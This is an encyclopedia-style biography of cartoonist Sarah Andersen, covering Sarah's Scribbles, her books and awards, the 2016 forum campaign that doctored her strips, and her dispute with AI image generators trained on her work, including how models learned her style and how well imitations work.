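# Sarah Andersen, cartoonist of Sarah's Scribbles and plaintiff against AI image generators

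## How an art student's sketches became a full-time webcomic

Sarah Andersen is an American cartoonist who draws *Sarah's Scribbles*, a webcomic (a comic published first, and usually for free, online). The strip is also syndicated; in syndication, an agency licenses a comic and distributes it to newspapers and websites. Andersen became part of the debate over AI because image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions, could imitate her drawings when a user typed in her name. In January 2023, she and other artists sued companies behind these generators.

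Andersen had wanted to be an illustrator since about the fourth grade, she said in Drunk Monkeys' *Sarah Andersen*, a literary magazine interview dated 2015 but given while she was still at college. She studied illustration at the Maryland Institute College of Art and graduated in 2014, according to MCAF's *About Sarah Andersen*, a comics festival's biography. Her finals were papers for the academic classes and finished illustrations for the main ones. She was already making comics before college. In *Sarah Andersen (Sarah's Scribbles)*, a profile she wrote for the comics website GoComics a few months after graduating, she recalled high-school notebooks full of comics, a closet of manga, and a childhood spent reading the newspaper strips *Calvin and Hobbes* and *The Far Side*.

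Many of Andersen's teachers never saw the webcomic. Her cartooning looked so unlike her class work that she learned it alone, by trial and error, she explained in Things in Squares' *Interview with Sarah Andersen of Sarah's Scribbles* in October 2015. She credited the school with teaching her to work to deadlines and preparing her for the business side of freelancing. She said she knew from her degree that illustrators earned from $250 to more than $1,000 for a single piece, while she had seen cartoonists make original work for companies for about $35. The school seems to have prepared her less well for contracts. In a 2021 interview with the e-commerce company Shopify, she admitted that she had no agent when her first contracts arrived and did not fully understand what she was getting into.

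The only guidance she remembers about webcomics was a warning. In Popverse's *Sarah's Scribbles creator Sarah Andersen reflects on over a decade of webcomics*, from 2023, she summarized a textbook on making money from art: "Don't do webcomics. You will not make money." This was in 2010 or 2011, and the advice was reasonable enough. A few webcomics, such as *xkcd* and *The Oatmeal*, had done well, but Andersen recalls no structure for turning one into a career. She took her own comic lightly for some time. By the time of the Drunk Monkeys interview, tens of thousands of people followed the strip on Facebook, but she still described herself as working to become an illustrator. She planned to publish her illustrations under a pen name so that they would have to succeed without the comic's popularity.

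### Doodle Time

The comic began when Andersen, bored at work one day, drew a few strips in Microsoft Paint and posted them on the blogging site Tumblr. She also posted scans from her sketchbook.

The evidence that Andersen began the comic in 2011 is much better than the evidence for 2013, the year some biographies give. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, dates the first Tumblr comic to December 10, 2011, in its entry *Sarah's Scribbles*, and quotes the caption, "I decided to start posting comics I make about my life." In her New York Times essay *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It*, Andersen (2022) also gave the year as 2011 and her age as 19. She has repeatedly said that she started as a sophomore, and December 2011 fell in the second year of her four-year degree, which ended in 2014. In 2013 she would have been in her third or fourth year. Gander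 (2016), in *The illustrator whose cartoons sum up how hard being an adult is*, put the start slightly too early, in her first year.

The blog was called *Doodle Time* and at first mixed sketches with comics. Andersen eventually took down everything except the comics, she said in 2019 in GamesRadar+'s *What if Sarah from Sarah's Scribbles grew up?*. The name changed when the comic was syndicated. Andersen has said that GoComics asked whether she would consider a new title. But in *Sarah Andersen Packs More Of Her Best Comics*, an interview for the GoComics blog, Goellner reminded her that "we made you change the title" and asked whether she had forgiven them. She had, and thought the change "very much needed". "Scribbles" refers to her crude early drawings. The renaming probably dates from around 2014, since she described syndication as a recent achievement a few months after graduating.

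### What a strip looks like

The main character is a young woman with black bangs, wide eyes and a striped shirt, a nod to Calvin, the boy in *Calvin and Hobbes*. The animated film *Ponyo*, whose heroine's pupils dilate with her feelings, partly inspired the eyes. Before seeing it, Andersen drew eyes as plain black dots. The character's companion is a talking rabbit, modeled partly on a pet and partly on Hobbes, Calvin's stuffed tiger. Andersen added the rabbit so the character could talk through her thoughts with someone instead of only thinking to herself.

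The character's name is technically Sarah, but Andersen tries to keep it out of the panels. Readers write "This is so me" under the comics, and she told Things in Squares that a name would make the character more of an individual and harder to identify with.

When Andersen was a student, a strip took her two to three hours to draw. She would have an idea during the week, sketch it around Thursday, ink it with a brush and scan it. She then cleaned it up and added the panels in Photoshop, ready to post on Saturday. By late 2015 she was drawing directly in Photoshop with a tablet. Writing has always been harder for her than drawing. She sketches on lined paper to let herself be sloppy, edits for a long time, and told Shopify that she sometimes considers herself "much more of a writer than an artist".

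In the New York Times essay, Andersen described her early strips as less about a punch line than a question: "Do you feel this way too?" One example is a strip about not wanting children, which had drawn the most response of any when she spoke to Drunk Monkeys. The character says at one age after another that she has no interest in having children, and each time other people react with complete disbelief. The comedy comes from her repeating the same answer to people who assumed she would grow out of it, so the strip doesn't need to argue for or against having children. Andersen said she loved drawing something she thought nobody would relate to and then finding that a lot of people shared the feeling.

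Other early strips also repeat one line while the circumstances get worse or time passes. In one, the character has every ailment from a headache to a broken leg, and everybody's advice is to drink water. In another, a couple move through time, and the woman keeps asking the man whether he likes her. Andersen hesitated over that one because it was so sweet, but it became the most viral comic she had made. She called it "my magnum opus" in *Interview with Sarah Andersen* (2016), on a mental-health charity's website.

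The strips use very few words. TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogs storytelling devices, describes one from a long-running gag about an irregular menstrual cycle. The character cheerfully announces that she is all packed for her trip, and her uterus, also a character, cuts in to say that it is "our trip". After a silent beat, the uterus clears its throat and repeats the correction, and the character breaks into a sweat. The strip uses about a dozen words and ends on a facial expression. Publishers Weekly, reviewing the first print collection, *Adulthood Is a Myth*, also counted panels of "wordless, wide-eyed faces" among Andersen's funniest punch lines, though it conceded that the book would not speak to everyone.

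Andersen recognized the weakness of relatable humor while she was still a student. She complained that the internet favors the lowest common denominator, material that many people can relate to but that makes no clever point. She said she pushed herself to avoid it, though readers may disagree about whether a strip about hating the alarm clock succeeds.

### Free readers and a patchwork of income

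The alarm clock strip, "Waking Up", made Andersen well known. By July 2016 it had more than 128,000 notes, Tumblr's count of reactions such as likes and reposts, according to Know Your Meme. Her first Tumblr comic had about 4,800 on the same day. Tumblr users can repost a whole comic to their own followers, so once larger humor blogs such as Tastefully Offensive began reposting hers, each new strip could reach people who had never heard of her. Andersen also gives some of the credit to posting on a schedule.

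Volunteers brought the strip to more readers by translating it. They kept Andersen's signature, linked back to her site and named her as the creator, and some emailed her regularly about nuances. The Spanish translator lettered every panel by hand, as she does. In 2015 Andersen estimated that almost half her fans were Russian, largely thanks to a Russian fan page. Her estimate suggests that much of the early growth came from volunteers she had mostly never met. By then she had become more reluctant to let new translators work on the strip.

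She posted the comic on many sites. She told Publishers Weekly in 2024 that different platforms have different crowds and that a strip will sometimes take off on only one of them. In October 2016, Gander put her Instagram following at more than 611,000. Comics Beat's *Sales Charts* (2020) printed a list of the most viewed comics of 2019 on Tapas (formerly Tapastic), a site where artists can upload their comics for free. The list, which Tapas supplied, put *Sarah's Scribbles* second, with 46.9 million views and 176,200 subscribers. Lower down, it places some comics above others with more views, so the exact ranks may be unreliable. Views also overcount readers, since one person going through the archive could account for hundreds.

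An audience of this size did not provide a salary. "You can't just get syndicated and have that be your job," Andersen told Things in Squares. She advised other webcomic artists to prepare for a balancing act, and recommended merchandise, commissions, ads and crowdfunding. She herself received a share of revenue from Tapastic and GoComics, which she called passive income. Soon after graduating she was also writing comics for College Humor and designing an online class for Skillshare. Later she started a greeting card company with two other illustrators and drew for an *Invader Zim* comic book. She began publishing print collections in 2016. GoComics also made six animated shorts from the strip, the last of which Upchurch announced in *'Sarah's Scribbles' Final Animation Friday*.

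Andersen chose to sell merchandise early on. Nick Seluk, who draws *The Awkward Yeti* and had been selling his own products for a while, proposed that they work together, and they sketched ideas that led to products including a plush uterus and knee-high socks with the words "Don't shave". Andersen knew she was taking the opposite position from Bill Watterson, the creator of *Calvin and Hobbes*, who famously refused to merchandise the strip. She told Shopify that she admired Watterson's integrity but that artists still have a right to earn from their work, particularly small ones trying to find stability online.

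By 2021, Andersen was working closely with Seluk, her agent Seth Fishman, and an editor at her publisher, Andrews McMeel, but otherwise worked alone. She had chosen Fishman because she wanted someone who cared about artists' rights, and she said their first concern with any project was who could use *Sarah's Scribbles* and when.

That kind of control works on people who ask for a license. It does much less about images that free circulation has already put on thousands of other people's pages. Reposting spreads the complete comic, so anyone who sees it can save and change it. The fan translators had already shown how easy it was to replace the words and keep the pictures, and although they had permission, others could do the same without it. In 2015 Andersen said, knocking on wood, that she had never dealt with serious harassment. Late the next year hostile strangers began rewriting her strips,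 and image generators followed in 2022. Her plain style had helped readers take in a strip at a glance and pass it on, but Andersen has since said it was also one reason she was a target, since it "makes it easy to edit and mimic".

### From alarm clocks to Medusa

In 2016 Andersen expected to continue the strip for at least two more years. She said in *Interview with Sarah Andersen* that if she ever sorted out her anxiety and learned to look after herself, the character would presumably grow up, "but then there is nothing to write about".

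The strip outlasted those two years because its subjects changed. Early strips were about missed alarms, bad clothes, laziness, college finals and, above all, anxiety. In 2019 Andersen told GamesRadar+ that adulthood had meant accepting that she might never fit the "American Dream" version of it. By 2023 she had turned 30 and was writing about that and about the differences between generations, and she thought the strip could last a lifetime.

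The humor also became stranger. Andersen's own example, from 2021, is a comic in which she is an old lady who sees a dog and calls it a "dog-o", and nobody around her knows what she is talking about. The earlier strip about children also shows the character at a later age saying something that baffles other people, but it is about a pressure that many readers have felt, while this one imagines their slang going out of date. Around the same time, she started drawing Medusa and "biblically accurate angels", characters she said she had not been brave enough to introduce before.

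Part of that bravery came from caring less about numbers. Andersen used to compare each new comic with the ones that had gone viral, and a weak result could ruin her day. She told Shopify that she had come to accept failures as part of the process. She had also learned that she could not predict successes very well. She told Popverse that some of her biggest hits were strips from the scrap pile that she uploaded only because another deadline was due. Now that *Sarah's Scribbles* was established, she could also pause it, and it was not running when she spoke to Shopify because she was busy with a different series.

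By 2022 her pets and their quirks had become common subjects. In 2024 she told Publishers Weekly that she now wrote more about what she saw around her and the things she loved. She thought the move away from herself was good, "because I used to be all ego".

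## The books, Fangs and the awards

Andersen's print collections consist mostly of strips that are free to read online. In 2023, she told Popverse that she fills a book with about 80 of the strongest ones and 20 new ones. She draws the new strips around a theme, which she described to Publishers Weekly as "more in-depth than writing for the internet". She said that when she draws comics for a book, she doesn't have "the internet's immediate response hovering over my shoulder".

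### Five collections

Andrews McMeel has published all five *Sarah's Scribbles* collections. *Adulthood Is a Myth* (2016) introduced the format of single-gag strips, on subjects from managing a paycheck to getting a pedicure. *Publishers Weekly* said that much of the best material came from the embarrassing parts of life, and singled out the strips about social anxiety, including those on removing body hair and performing for social media.

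*Big Mushy Happy Lump* (2017) returned to periods, love and social anxiety. Publishers Weekly conceded that Andersen "treads familiar ground" and noted that short, easily shared comics about the everyday struggles of millennials were common by then. But it thought she had perfected and even elevated the form, and it found honesty under the silliness. *Herding Cats* (2018), her third book in three years, kept to the same format.

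The next collection, *Oddball*, came out in 2021, after Andersen had drawn two books unrelated to the strip. Drawing comics had become her job by then, and she joked about it in the book. Procrastination was still a subject, but Andrews McMeel's catalog, on its page for *Big Mushy Happy Lump*, also lists the trials of the creative process and the cuteness of kittens.

*Adulthood Is a Gift!* came out on October 1, 2024, and differs most from the others. It has the usual 100 comics, but Andrews McMeel also lists 15 essays, dozens of photos and sketches, and a sheet of stickers. The title refers back to the first book. Andersen told Popverse that she wanted to reflect on adulthood now that she was over 30, and to complete what the first book had begun.

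In 2024 Andersen told RtoR, a mental-health website that had first interviewed her eight years earlier, that her audience was very much millennial and was "growing up alongside me". She doubted that they would still respond to some of the comics from her early twenties.

The essays are about what Andersen has learned as an adult and as a cartoonist. She told RtoR that in them she reflects on her career and "what it means to be an artist in this world", and that the book was in many ways the first time she had looked back in *Sarah's Scribbles*. Neither she nor her publisher mentions AI when describing the essays, and she discussed it as a separate subject in both interviews. The essays may still cover it, since she was already suing the image-generator companies while she worked on the book.

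*Adulthood Is a Gift!* appears to be Andersen's latest collection as of December 2026. The newer titles are planners, most recently Simon & Schuster's *Sarah's Scribbles 2027 Monthly/Weekly Planner Calendar*, which went on sale in July 2026.

### Cheshire Crossing

Andersen drew the graphic novel *Cheshire Crossing* (2019) from a story by Andy Weir, the author of *The Martian*. Weir had made an earlier version as a webcomic, which Andersen redrew from scratch. The story brings together Alice from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and Wendy from *Peter Pan* at a boarding school called Cheshire Crossing.

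A cartoonist who usually writes and draws alone has to give up some control when she collaborates. Andersen told RtoR that she sometimes starts with a clear image of what she wants, but has learned that it is good to let the other person take the work somewhere she hadn't planned. She was talking about collaboration in general and didn't discuss *Cheshire Crossing*.

### Fangs

Andersen wrote *Fangs* in six months while redrawing Weir's comic, according to the encyclopedia entry *Fangs (webtoon)*. She expected it to be a small passion project. In 2023 she told Popverse that she thought it was her bestselling work but would have to check the numbers.

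In *Fangs*, Elsie, a 326-year-old vampire, meets Jimmy, a werewolf in his twenties, in a bar full of monsters, and they start dating. Short scenes follow the early stages of their relationship, most of them built around a joke about what vampires and werewolves are supposed to be like. In one, somebody accidentally eats garlic before a kiss. In another, which Gilmore (2021) quotes in notes for a comics discussion group at the University of Illinois, one character asks whether the other ever dated a vampire, and the other replies, "Yeah! He sucked."

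*Fangs* looks very different from *Sarah's Scribbles*. Andersen had liked vintage illustration and the macabre at art school, and she told Popverse that the book's style and tone were much closer to the work she did there. *Fangs* reminded Popverse's interviewer of Edward Gorey, an American illustrator known for elegant and morbid little books. The idea began with a vampire and a werewolf talking in a bar, and Andersen saw it as a chance to "go back to my education".

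She also knew the genre well. In high school she had loved the extravagance of Anne Rice's vampires. She said vampires started out terrifying, became more charming with Dracula and eventually turned into objects of desire. With so many versions to choose from, she felt free to write her own ideal vampire.

Andersen also released *Fangs* differently from *Sarah's Scribbles*, which she posts on as many sites as she can. She sold Tapas the exclusive rights to the online run of *Fangs*. *Fangs (webtoon)* reports 76 episodes there between October 31, 2019 and July 2, 2020. The book followed on September 1 with those episodes and 25 more. The share of new material was close to that of a *Sarah's Scribbles* collection, but instead of just adding jokes, the new episodes told Tapas readers how the story ended.

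*Fangs* reached the *New York Times* bestseller list for graphic books and manga in October 2020. Andersen told Popverse that *Sarah's Scribbles* had never made the *Times* list, and that she was "floored" to see *Fangs* get there "from a small corner on the internet". She had assumed that a comic confined to one site would lack the viral reach of *Sarah's Scribbles*.

Two series are too few to show much about how free readers become buyers, and Andersen was already well known when *Fangs* came out. But the fame of *Sarah's Scribbles* doesn't seem to fully explain the book's success. People at conventions who know her from the strip are often shocked to learn that she also made *Fangs*, so at least some of the strip's readers hadn't connected the two.

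Reviewers mostly liked *Fangs*. *Fangs is a Sharp and Cozy Package*, on Women Write About Comics, recommended it to anyone who prefers their spookiness "kind and romantic". *Fangs by Sarah Andersen* (Foster, 2021), on an art librarians' site, praised the tenderness between the couple. *Finding your love (hold the garlic)* (Jane J, 2024), a public library's review, said the book would keep readers smiling from beginning to end, but called the jokes "sometimes groanworthy".

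The less favorable comments are about how little happens. Gilmore noted that the couple face few conflicts and the story jumps ahead quickly, but thought this helped keep it light. On NetGalley, a site that gives out advance copies of books, one reader enjoyed the puns but found the book very short and wished for "a linear story rather than snippets". Another liked it but preferred *Sarah's Scribbles*. The complaint about snippets has some merit, because Andersen wrote *Fangs* as a series of episodes that each had to work alone on a phone screen. Almost every page ends on a punch line, which leaves little room for the couple to have problems.

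### Cryptid Club

Because *Fangs* succeeded, Andersen came to believe she could write about things that fascinated her without first considering whether readers would relate to them. In her early twenties she had thought of *Sarah's Scribbles* as "the thing I do". After *Fangs* she saw herself as a more versatile artist, and she made her next series about cryptids, creatures such as Mothman that people report seeing but nobody has shown to exist.

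She made *Cryptid Club* during the COVID lockdowns, when she had a break from juggling deadlines and book tours. It ran first on Webtoon, a large webcomics platform, and became a book in September 2022. The monsters are perhaps less of a departure than Andersen suggested, as readers of *Sarah's Scribbles* would recognize the character described in the book's blurb. According to the blurb, which RtoR reprinted, people who hate social gatherings and dodge cameras may have a lot in common with their local cryptid.

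Publishers Weekly's *Books by Sarah Andersen and Complete Book Reviews* calls the book "amusing if slight" and describes it as loosely connected snippets about monsters' everyday lives. The judges of the Eisner Awards, among the best-known prizes in American comics, thought more of it and nominated it in two categories.

### Awards

Readers or fans voted on the three Goodreads awards and one of the Ringo Awards in the table below. People who work in comics decided the others.

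| Year | Award and category | Work | Result | Who votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Goodreads Choice, Graphic Novels & Comics | *Adulthood Is a Myth* | Won | Readers |
| 2017 | Goodreads Choice, Graphic Novels & Comics | *Big Mushy Happy Lump* | Won | Readers |
| 2018 | Goodreads Choice, Graphic Novels & Comics | *Herding Cats* | Won | Readers |
| 2018 | Ringo, Best Comic Strip or Panel | *Sarah's Scribbles* | Won | Comics creators |
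| 2020 | Ringo, Favorite New Series | *Fangs* | Won | Fans |
| 2021 | Ringo, Best Webcomic | *Fangs* | Won | Comics creators |
| 2021 | Ringo, Best Humor Webcomic | *Sarah's Scribbles* | Won | Comics creators |
| 2021 | Eisner, Best Humor Publication | *Fangs* | Nominated | Comics professionals |
| 2023 | Eisner, Best Humor Publication | *Cryptid Club* | Nominated | Comics professionals |
| 2023 | Eisner, Best Writer/Artist | *Cryptid Club* | Nominated | Comics professionals |
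| 2023 | National Cartoonists Society, Online Comics: Short Form | *Sarah's Scribbles* | Won | Society members |
| 2024 | National Cartoonists Society, Online Comics: Short Form | *Sarah's Scribbles* | Nominated | Society members |
| 2025 | Eisner, Best Humor Publication | *Adulthood Is a Gift!* | Nominated | Comics professionals |
| 2025 | Harvey, Digital Book of the Year | *Sarah's Scribbles* | Won | Comics professionals |

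Simon & Schuster, which distributes Andersen's collections, lists her three wins in the Goodreads awards. Users of the book-review site vote for the winners, which favors writers who already have a large following, as Andersen did by 2016. The wins are therefore better evidence of her readers' loyalty than of how her books compared with their rivals.

Fans and a jury choose the nominees for the Ringo Awards, named after the comics artist Mike Wieringo, but in most categories only people with a professional credit for making comics can vote for the winner, according to File 770's *2021 Ringo Awards* (2021). *Sarah's Scribbles* won in one of these categories in 2018, as The Beat's *2018 Ringo Award Winners Announced* recorded. In 2020, *Fangs* won one of the few prizes that fans decide, Comic Watch reported. Some biographies credit *Fangs* with both of Andersen's 2021 prizes, but Smash Pages'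 *Winners announced for the 2021 Ringo Awards* (2021) lists *Sarah's Scribbles* as the winner of the humor prize.

Andersen has not won an Eisner. A small panel of judges picks the nominees, and creators, editors, publishers, distributors and retailers vote on the winners. *Fangs* lost to a Superman comic about Jimmy Olsen, according to Gizmodo Australia. In 2023 the prize for best writer/artist went to Kate Beaton for *Ducks*, a memoir of working in Canada's oil sands, Comic Watch reported. *Adulthood Is a Gift!* lost to Tara Booth's *Processing* in 2025. Comic-Con's *Nominees Announced for 2026 Will Eisner Comic Industry Awards* (2026), which covers work published in 2025, does not list Andersen.

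Andersen won the short webcomics category at the National Cartoonists Society's 2023 awards. Simon & Schuster advertises her as a "Reuben Award winning artist", which is slightly inaccurate because the Reuben is the society's award for cartoonist of the year. Smash Pages' *Hilary B. Price wins the 2023 Reuben Award* (2024) names Price, who draws the newspaper comic *Rhymes with Orange*, as that year's winner. The society nominated Andersen again the following year, when Reza Farazmand won, according to The Daily Cartoonist.

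Her most recent award is the Harvey, which she won at New York Comic Con in October 2025. A committee chose the nominees and industry professionals chose the winners, according to Publishers Weekly's *37th Harvey Awards Highlight Indie Publishers*. The article credited the win to GoComics and noted that the site had beaten the much larger Webtoon. The official announcement from the Harvey Awards (2025) misspelled her name as "Anderson", as GoComics had when it congratulated her on the cartoonists' society award.

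## How the drawings were copied, first by hand and then by AI

In late 2016, users of /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, began turning *Sarah's Scribbles* into racist propaganda. Andersen could not think of any incident that had provoked them. In a *New York Times* essay of December 31, 2022, she wrote that in hindsight she was a typical target because she was a woman, her comics leaned feminist, and her drawings were simple enough to alter.

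### Edited strips and a homemade typeface

Some users redrew the strips and others changed only the words. The altered strips promoted genocide and denied the Holocaust. They spread on sites such as Twitter and Reddit, which rarely took them down.

Like the fan translators before them, the forgers could replace the words without changing the drawings, and a shocked or delighted face goes with almost any sentence. One fake Andersen reproduced in the essay combined her own drawings with new text. She thought it would have been almost indistinguishable from her work if the words had fitted the speech bubbles better.

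Someone appeared to have made a typeface from Andersen's handwriting, which meant that anyone could fake her captions by typing, without studying her letters. Andersen considers her handwriting as personal as her name or the color of her eyes, and she wrote that whoever made the typeface seemed to be trying "to program a piece of my soul".

Most of the edits were crude, but some people believed them. Andersen received outraged messages and had to make her position clear to her publisher. Strangers called late at night, and she had to change her number. She also began to write differently, trying to guess how someone might twist each drawing. This was a serious restriction, because her method was to admit something embarrassing and see who else felt the same. The fake version of herself still troubled her years after the campaign ended.

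Andersen believes she saved her career because the fakes took time to make. Somebody had to edit or draw every picture, so she could outpace the people making them. Her explanation is more convincing for the redrawn strips than for the ones with new text, which can't have taken long once the typeface existed.

### How a name became a prompt

In October 2022, a fan sent Andersen a picture over Twitter that an image generator had made from a prompt containing her name. It was only roughly in her style, and the fan doesn't seem to have meant any harm, but it disturbed her that typing her name was enough to produce an imitation. She then tried several generators herself, and most of them produced the black hair, bangs and striped T-shirt from her comics.

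Nobody had to tell the generators who Andersen was. Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released in August 2022, learned to connect names with pictures roughly like this:

1. LAION, a German nonprofit, went through an archive of web pages looking for images with alt text, the short description that a website attaches to a picture for search engines and for people who use screen readers.
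2. LAION treated the alt text as a caption and used another AI model to discard images that didn't match theirs. It published the remaining captions, with the web addresses of the images, as LAION-5B.
3. Stable Diffusion's developers downloaded some of the images as a training set. They covered each one with random noise and had the model predict the noise, using the caption as a clue. After every attempt, the training software adjusted the model slightly to reduce its error.
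4. Where captions containing "Sarah Andersen" kept turning up with black bangs and striped shirts, the model made smaller errors if it treated the name as a sign of those features.
5. When a user types the name, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by the prompt. The features that went with the name appear in a picture that Andersen never drew.

A generator could learn the look of the strip from uncaptioned images, but captions that name Andersen let users request that look by typing her name. Labelling work well can therefore make an artist easier to imitate. *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (Heikkilä, 2022) profiled Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator who had added English alt text to his pictures. The descriptions helped people with visual impairments, but they also made the pictures easy to scrape and match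 with prompts. Andersen's fan translators had been careful to name her as the creator, which may have strengthened the link between her name and her drawings.

Artists also couldn't keep their work out of the training set by controlling their own websites. Heikkilä reported that the technologist Andy Baio had examined 12 million of the roughly 600 million images used to train Stable Diffusion, and that a large share came from third-party sites such as Pinterest. Reposting had made Andersen famous, and it had also put her work on many such sites.

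Andersen searched LAION-5B for her work with Have I Been Trained, a site built by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, and the results filled her desktop screen. The search proves that her work was in the index, but not which of her pictures the developers used, since they used only 600 million of the 5.8 billion images listed, about a tenth. The generated pictures are better evidence that models had learned from her strips. Andersen added that most, if not all, generators had her work in their data. This was a reasonable guess, but it couldn't be confirmed for every generator, since OpenAI, for instance, had not published the training set of its generator, DALL-E.

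Midjourney, another popular generator, later connected artists' names with styles quite openly. When users asked it to describe an image, it could suggest artists' names for the prompt, according to The Decoder's *Artists fume as new Midjourney v6 feature suggests their names for prompts*. The Art Newspaper (2024) reported on a leaked document, the "Midjourney Style List", that named about 16,000 artists.

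### The shadow self

The essay connects the two episodes. In 2016, impersonating Andersen took time and a little skill. A generator supplies the skill and returns several pictures in seconds. It can do so because its makers trained it on artists' work, without asking them. Andersen concludes that many more people will have a "shadow self", her term for a false double they never agreed to. She includes copies of faces and handwriting as well as drawing styles, and expects members of marginalized groups to suffer most. Her example is the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whose likeness people had already put into fake pornography.

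Andersen's argument contains two separate complaints: that generators make impersonation easy, and that companies took the training images without consent. A remedy for one may do nothing for the other. A generator trained only on licensed pictures could still help a harasser impersonate someone, particularly if the harasser can upload an example, while a company that had taken everything without permission could still program its generator not to imitate anybody. Andersen has reason to make both complaints, as a former target of harassment and as an author.

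Her fear of automated harassment was also a prediction. The essay doesn't describe any hateful picture made from her work with AI. The largest companies have since built filters against such material. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report from September 2026, describes tests of its current image models with prompts designed to break its rules. About 0.4 percent of the prompts for hateful content produced a forbidden picture that got past the filters. OpenAI did not report a separate test with doctored comic strips, where an innocent drawing carries a hateful caption. A harasser can also use an open model without filters, as Andersen pointed out in 2022, or edit the text by hand, as the 4chan users did.

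### Checking the essay's facts

Andersen wrote in her essay that Stable Diffusion alone had more than 10 million daily users. The number came from Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, who gave it as a total across all channels when the company was announcing new funding in October 2022. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his claim and added that DreamStudio, the company's commercial website for the model, had well over one million users. His figure may be right, but it was the company's own estimate, and Andersen presented it as fact.

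Andersen was right that Stability AI had paid for at least part of LAION's work. It funded LAION-5B together with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and a firm named Doodlebot. But the essay also describes LAION as Stability AI's "nonprofit research arm", which goes too far and is hard to reconcile with her own remark that LAION was technically separate. Heikkilä described LAION as independent of Stability AI. LAION compiled the index but did not build the generator. Stability AI can still be criticized for helping to pay for a nonprofit's research data and then selling a product based on it.

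Andersen wrote that Rutkowski's name had been used in more than 100,000 prompts, and linked to Heikkilä's article, which gives a figure of about 93,000. Heikkilä's number came from Lexica, a website that tracked over 10 million Stable Diffusion images and their prompts. It was three months old when Andersen's essay appeared, and the true figure had very likely passed 100,000 by then. Rutkowski later put it at more than 400,000 since September 2022, according to PC Gamer. In Heikkilä's count, Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci each had about 2,000 or fewer.

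Rutkowski's experience also supports the idea of a false double better than Andersen's own did at the time. He first thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name online and found pictures under it that he hadn't made.

The essay's claim that LAION's data included violent images, medical records and nonconsensual pornography understated the problem. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the index and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

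### Human artists borrow too

A common objection is that artists have always learned from each other. *The Most-Used Prompts For AI Videos and Images*, by the video-software company Kapwing, quotes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who describes art history as "the history of people borrowing and adapting techniques and tropes". Andersen herself borrowed from *Calvin and Hobbes* and *Ponyo*.

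Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom Kapwing also quotes, reply that some styles are so distinctive that they become almost synonymous with a person's identity. This fits Andersen's case quite well. She borrowed a shirt from Bill Watterson for a different character and a different kind of joke, whereas a user who types her name into an image generator is asking for her whole look.

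Andersen has replied that the process is different. In the essay she argued that people who copy her can't help varying details such as the weight of a line, and that they bring their own humanity to the work. She told Popverse in 2023 that a brain is "completely different" from a generator that uses large amounts of data to make something new. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why copying by machine should require permission when copying by hand doesn't. The people who redrew her strips in 2016 also brought their humanity to the work, and what they added was worse than anything the fan's generator produced.

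Her point about effort is the stronger one. An art student who spends years learning to draw like Andersen is only one imitator, and will probably develop a different style along the way. A company that trains an image generator on her strips lets all its users imitate her style immediately, including those with no interest in drawing.

### How good the imitations have become

Andersen conceded that none of the generators she had tried could mimic her well enough to threaten her career directly, but she was almost certain that this would change. Four years later, the evidence is mixed, partly because users can now ask for an imitation in more than one way.

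Typing an artist's name into a prompt has become a less reliable way to copy their style. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025), which cites Andersen's essay on the potential harm to artists, presents a collection of 1.95 million images made using the names of 110 artists, most of them chosen because they were popular in prompts. To measure a name's effect, the researchers generated pictures with and without it, keeping the rest of the prompt and the random starting noise the same. They scored how similar the two pictures were, with 1 meaning identical, so a lower score means the name changed more.

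| Generator | Short prompt | Long, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| SDXL | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.63 | 0.82 |

Artists' names had the most influence in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the three models and a close relative of the software Andersen wrote about. In all three, names mattered less when the prompt contained many other instructions. Su and colleagues also tried two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, but left them out of the collection because artists' names often had little or no effect on the style. They suspected that the developers had filtered the training data. They also noted that a user might still get the style by describing it, which would be fairly easy with Andersen's character.

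A user can also upload an example. In *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) asked twelve contemporary artists for three works each and had ChatGPT make two new images in the style of each work. On average, the artists rated the results 3.58 out of 10 for how much they recognized their own style and 4.83 for artistic value. ChatGPT matched colors and textures closely but did much worse on composition. The composition result is hard to interpret because the prompt had asked for a different composition. The low ratings suggest that Andersen's concession still holds for many artists. But these artists were judging imitations of their own work, which included sculptures and installations, and a cartoon character with fixed features is probably easier to copy.

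The third method, which Su and colleagues did not test, is to train a model further on one artist's pictures. Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work from its models. Harrison Dupré reported in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that someone then made a generator specifically for Rutkowski's style. The original developer can't enforce an artist's wishes when anyone can download and modify its model.

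According to instructions published by Willison (2023), OpenAI told ChatGPT in 2023 not to imitate artists who had worked in the past 100 years. If a user named one, ChatGPT was to replace the name in the prompt with a description of the work: three adjectives for the style, an artistic movement or era, and the artist's medium.

In March 2025, OpenAI released a much better image generator inside ChatGPT, and users posted a flood of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI had set the generator to refuse requests for the style of a living artist, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, but it still allowed the styles of studios, The Decoder reported. It isn't clear whether the refusal would cover *Sarah's Scribbles*, since a user can ask for the strip by its title without naming Andersen.

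OpenAI does not mention living artists in either of its 2026 safety reports, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the one for version 2.5. It may have kept the refusal anyway, since it based the newer safeguards on the older ones. Midjourney users have gone on naming people in their prompts. Creative Bloq's *New figures show which artists are most ripped off using Midjourney* reported that Kapwing counted 92,378 prompts naming the film director Wes Anderson. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* is stricter, barring AI images that refer to artists by name from its stock-image marketplace, even with a phrase such as "inspired by". The policy does not limit what people can generate elsewhere.

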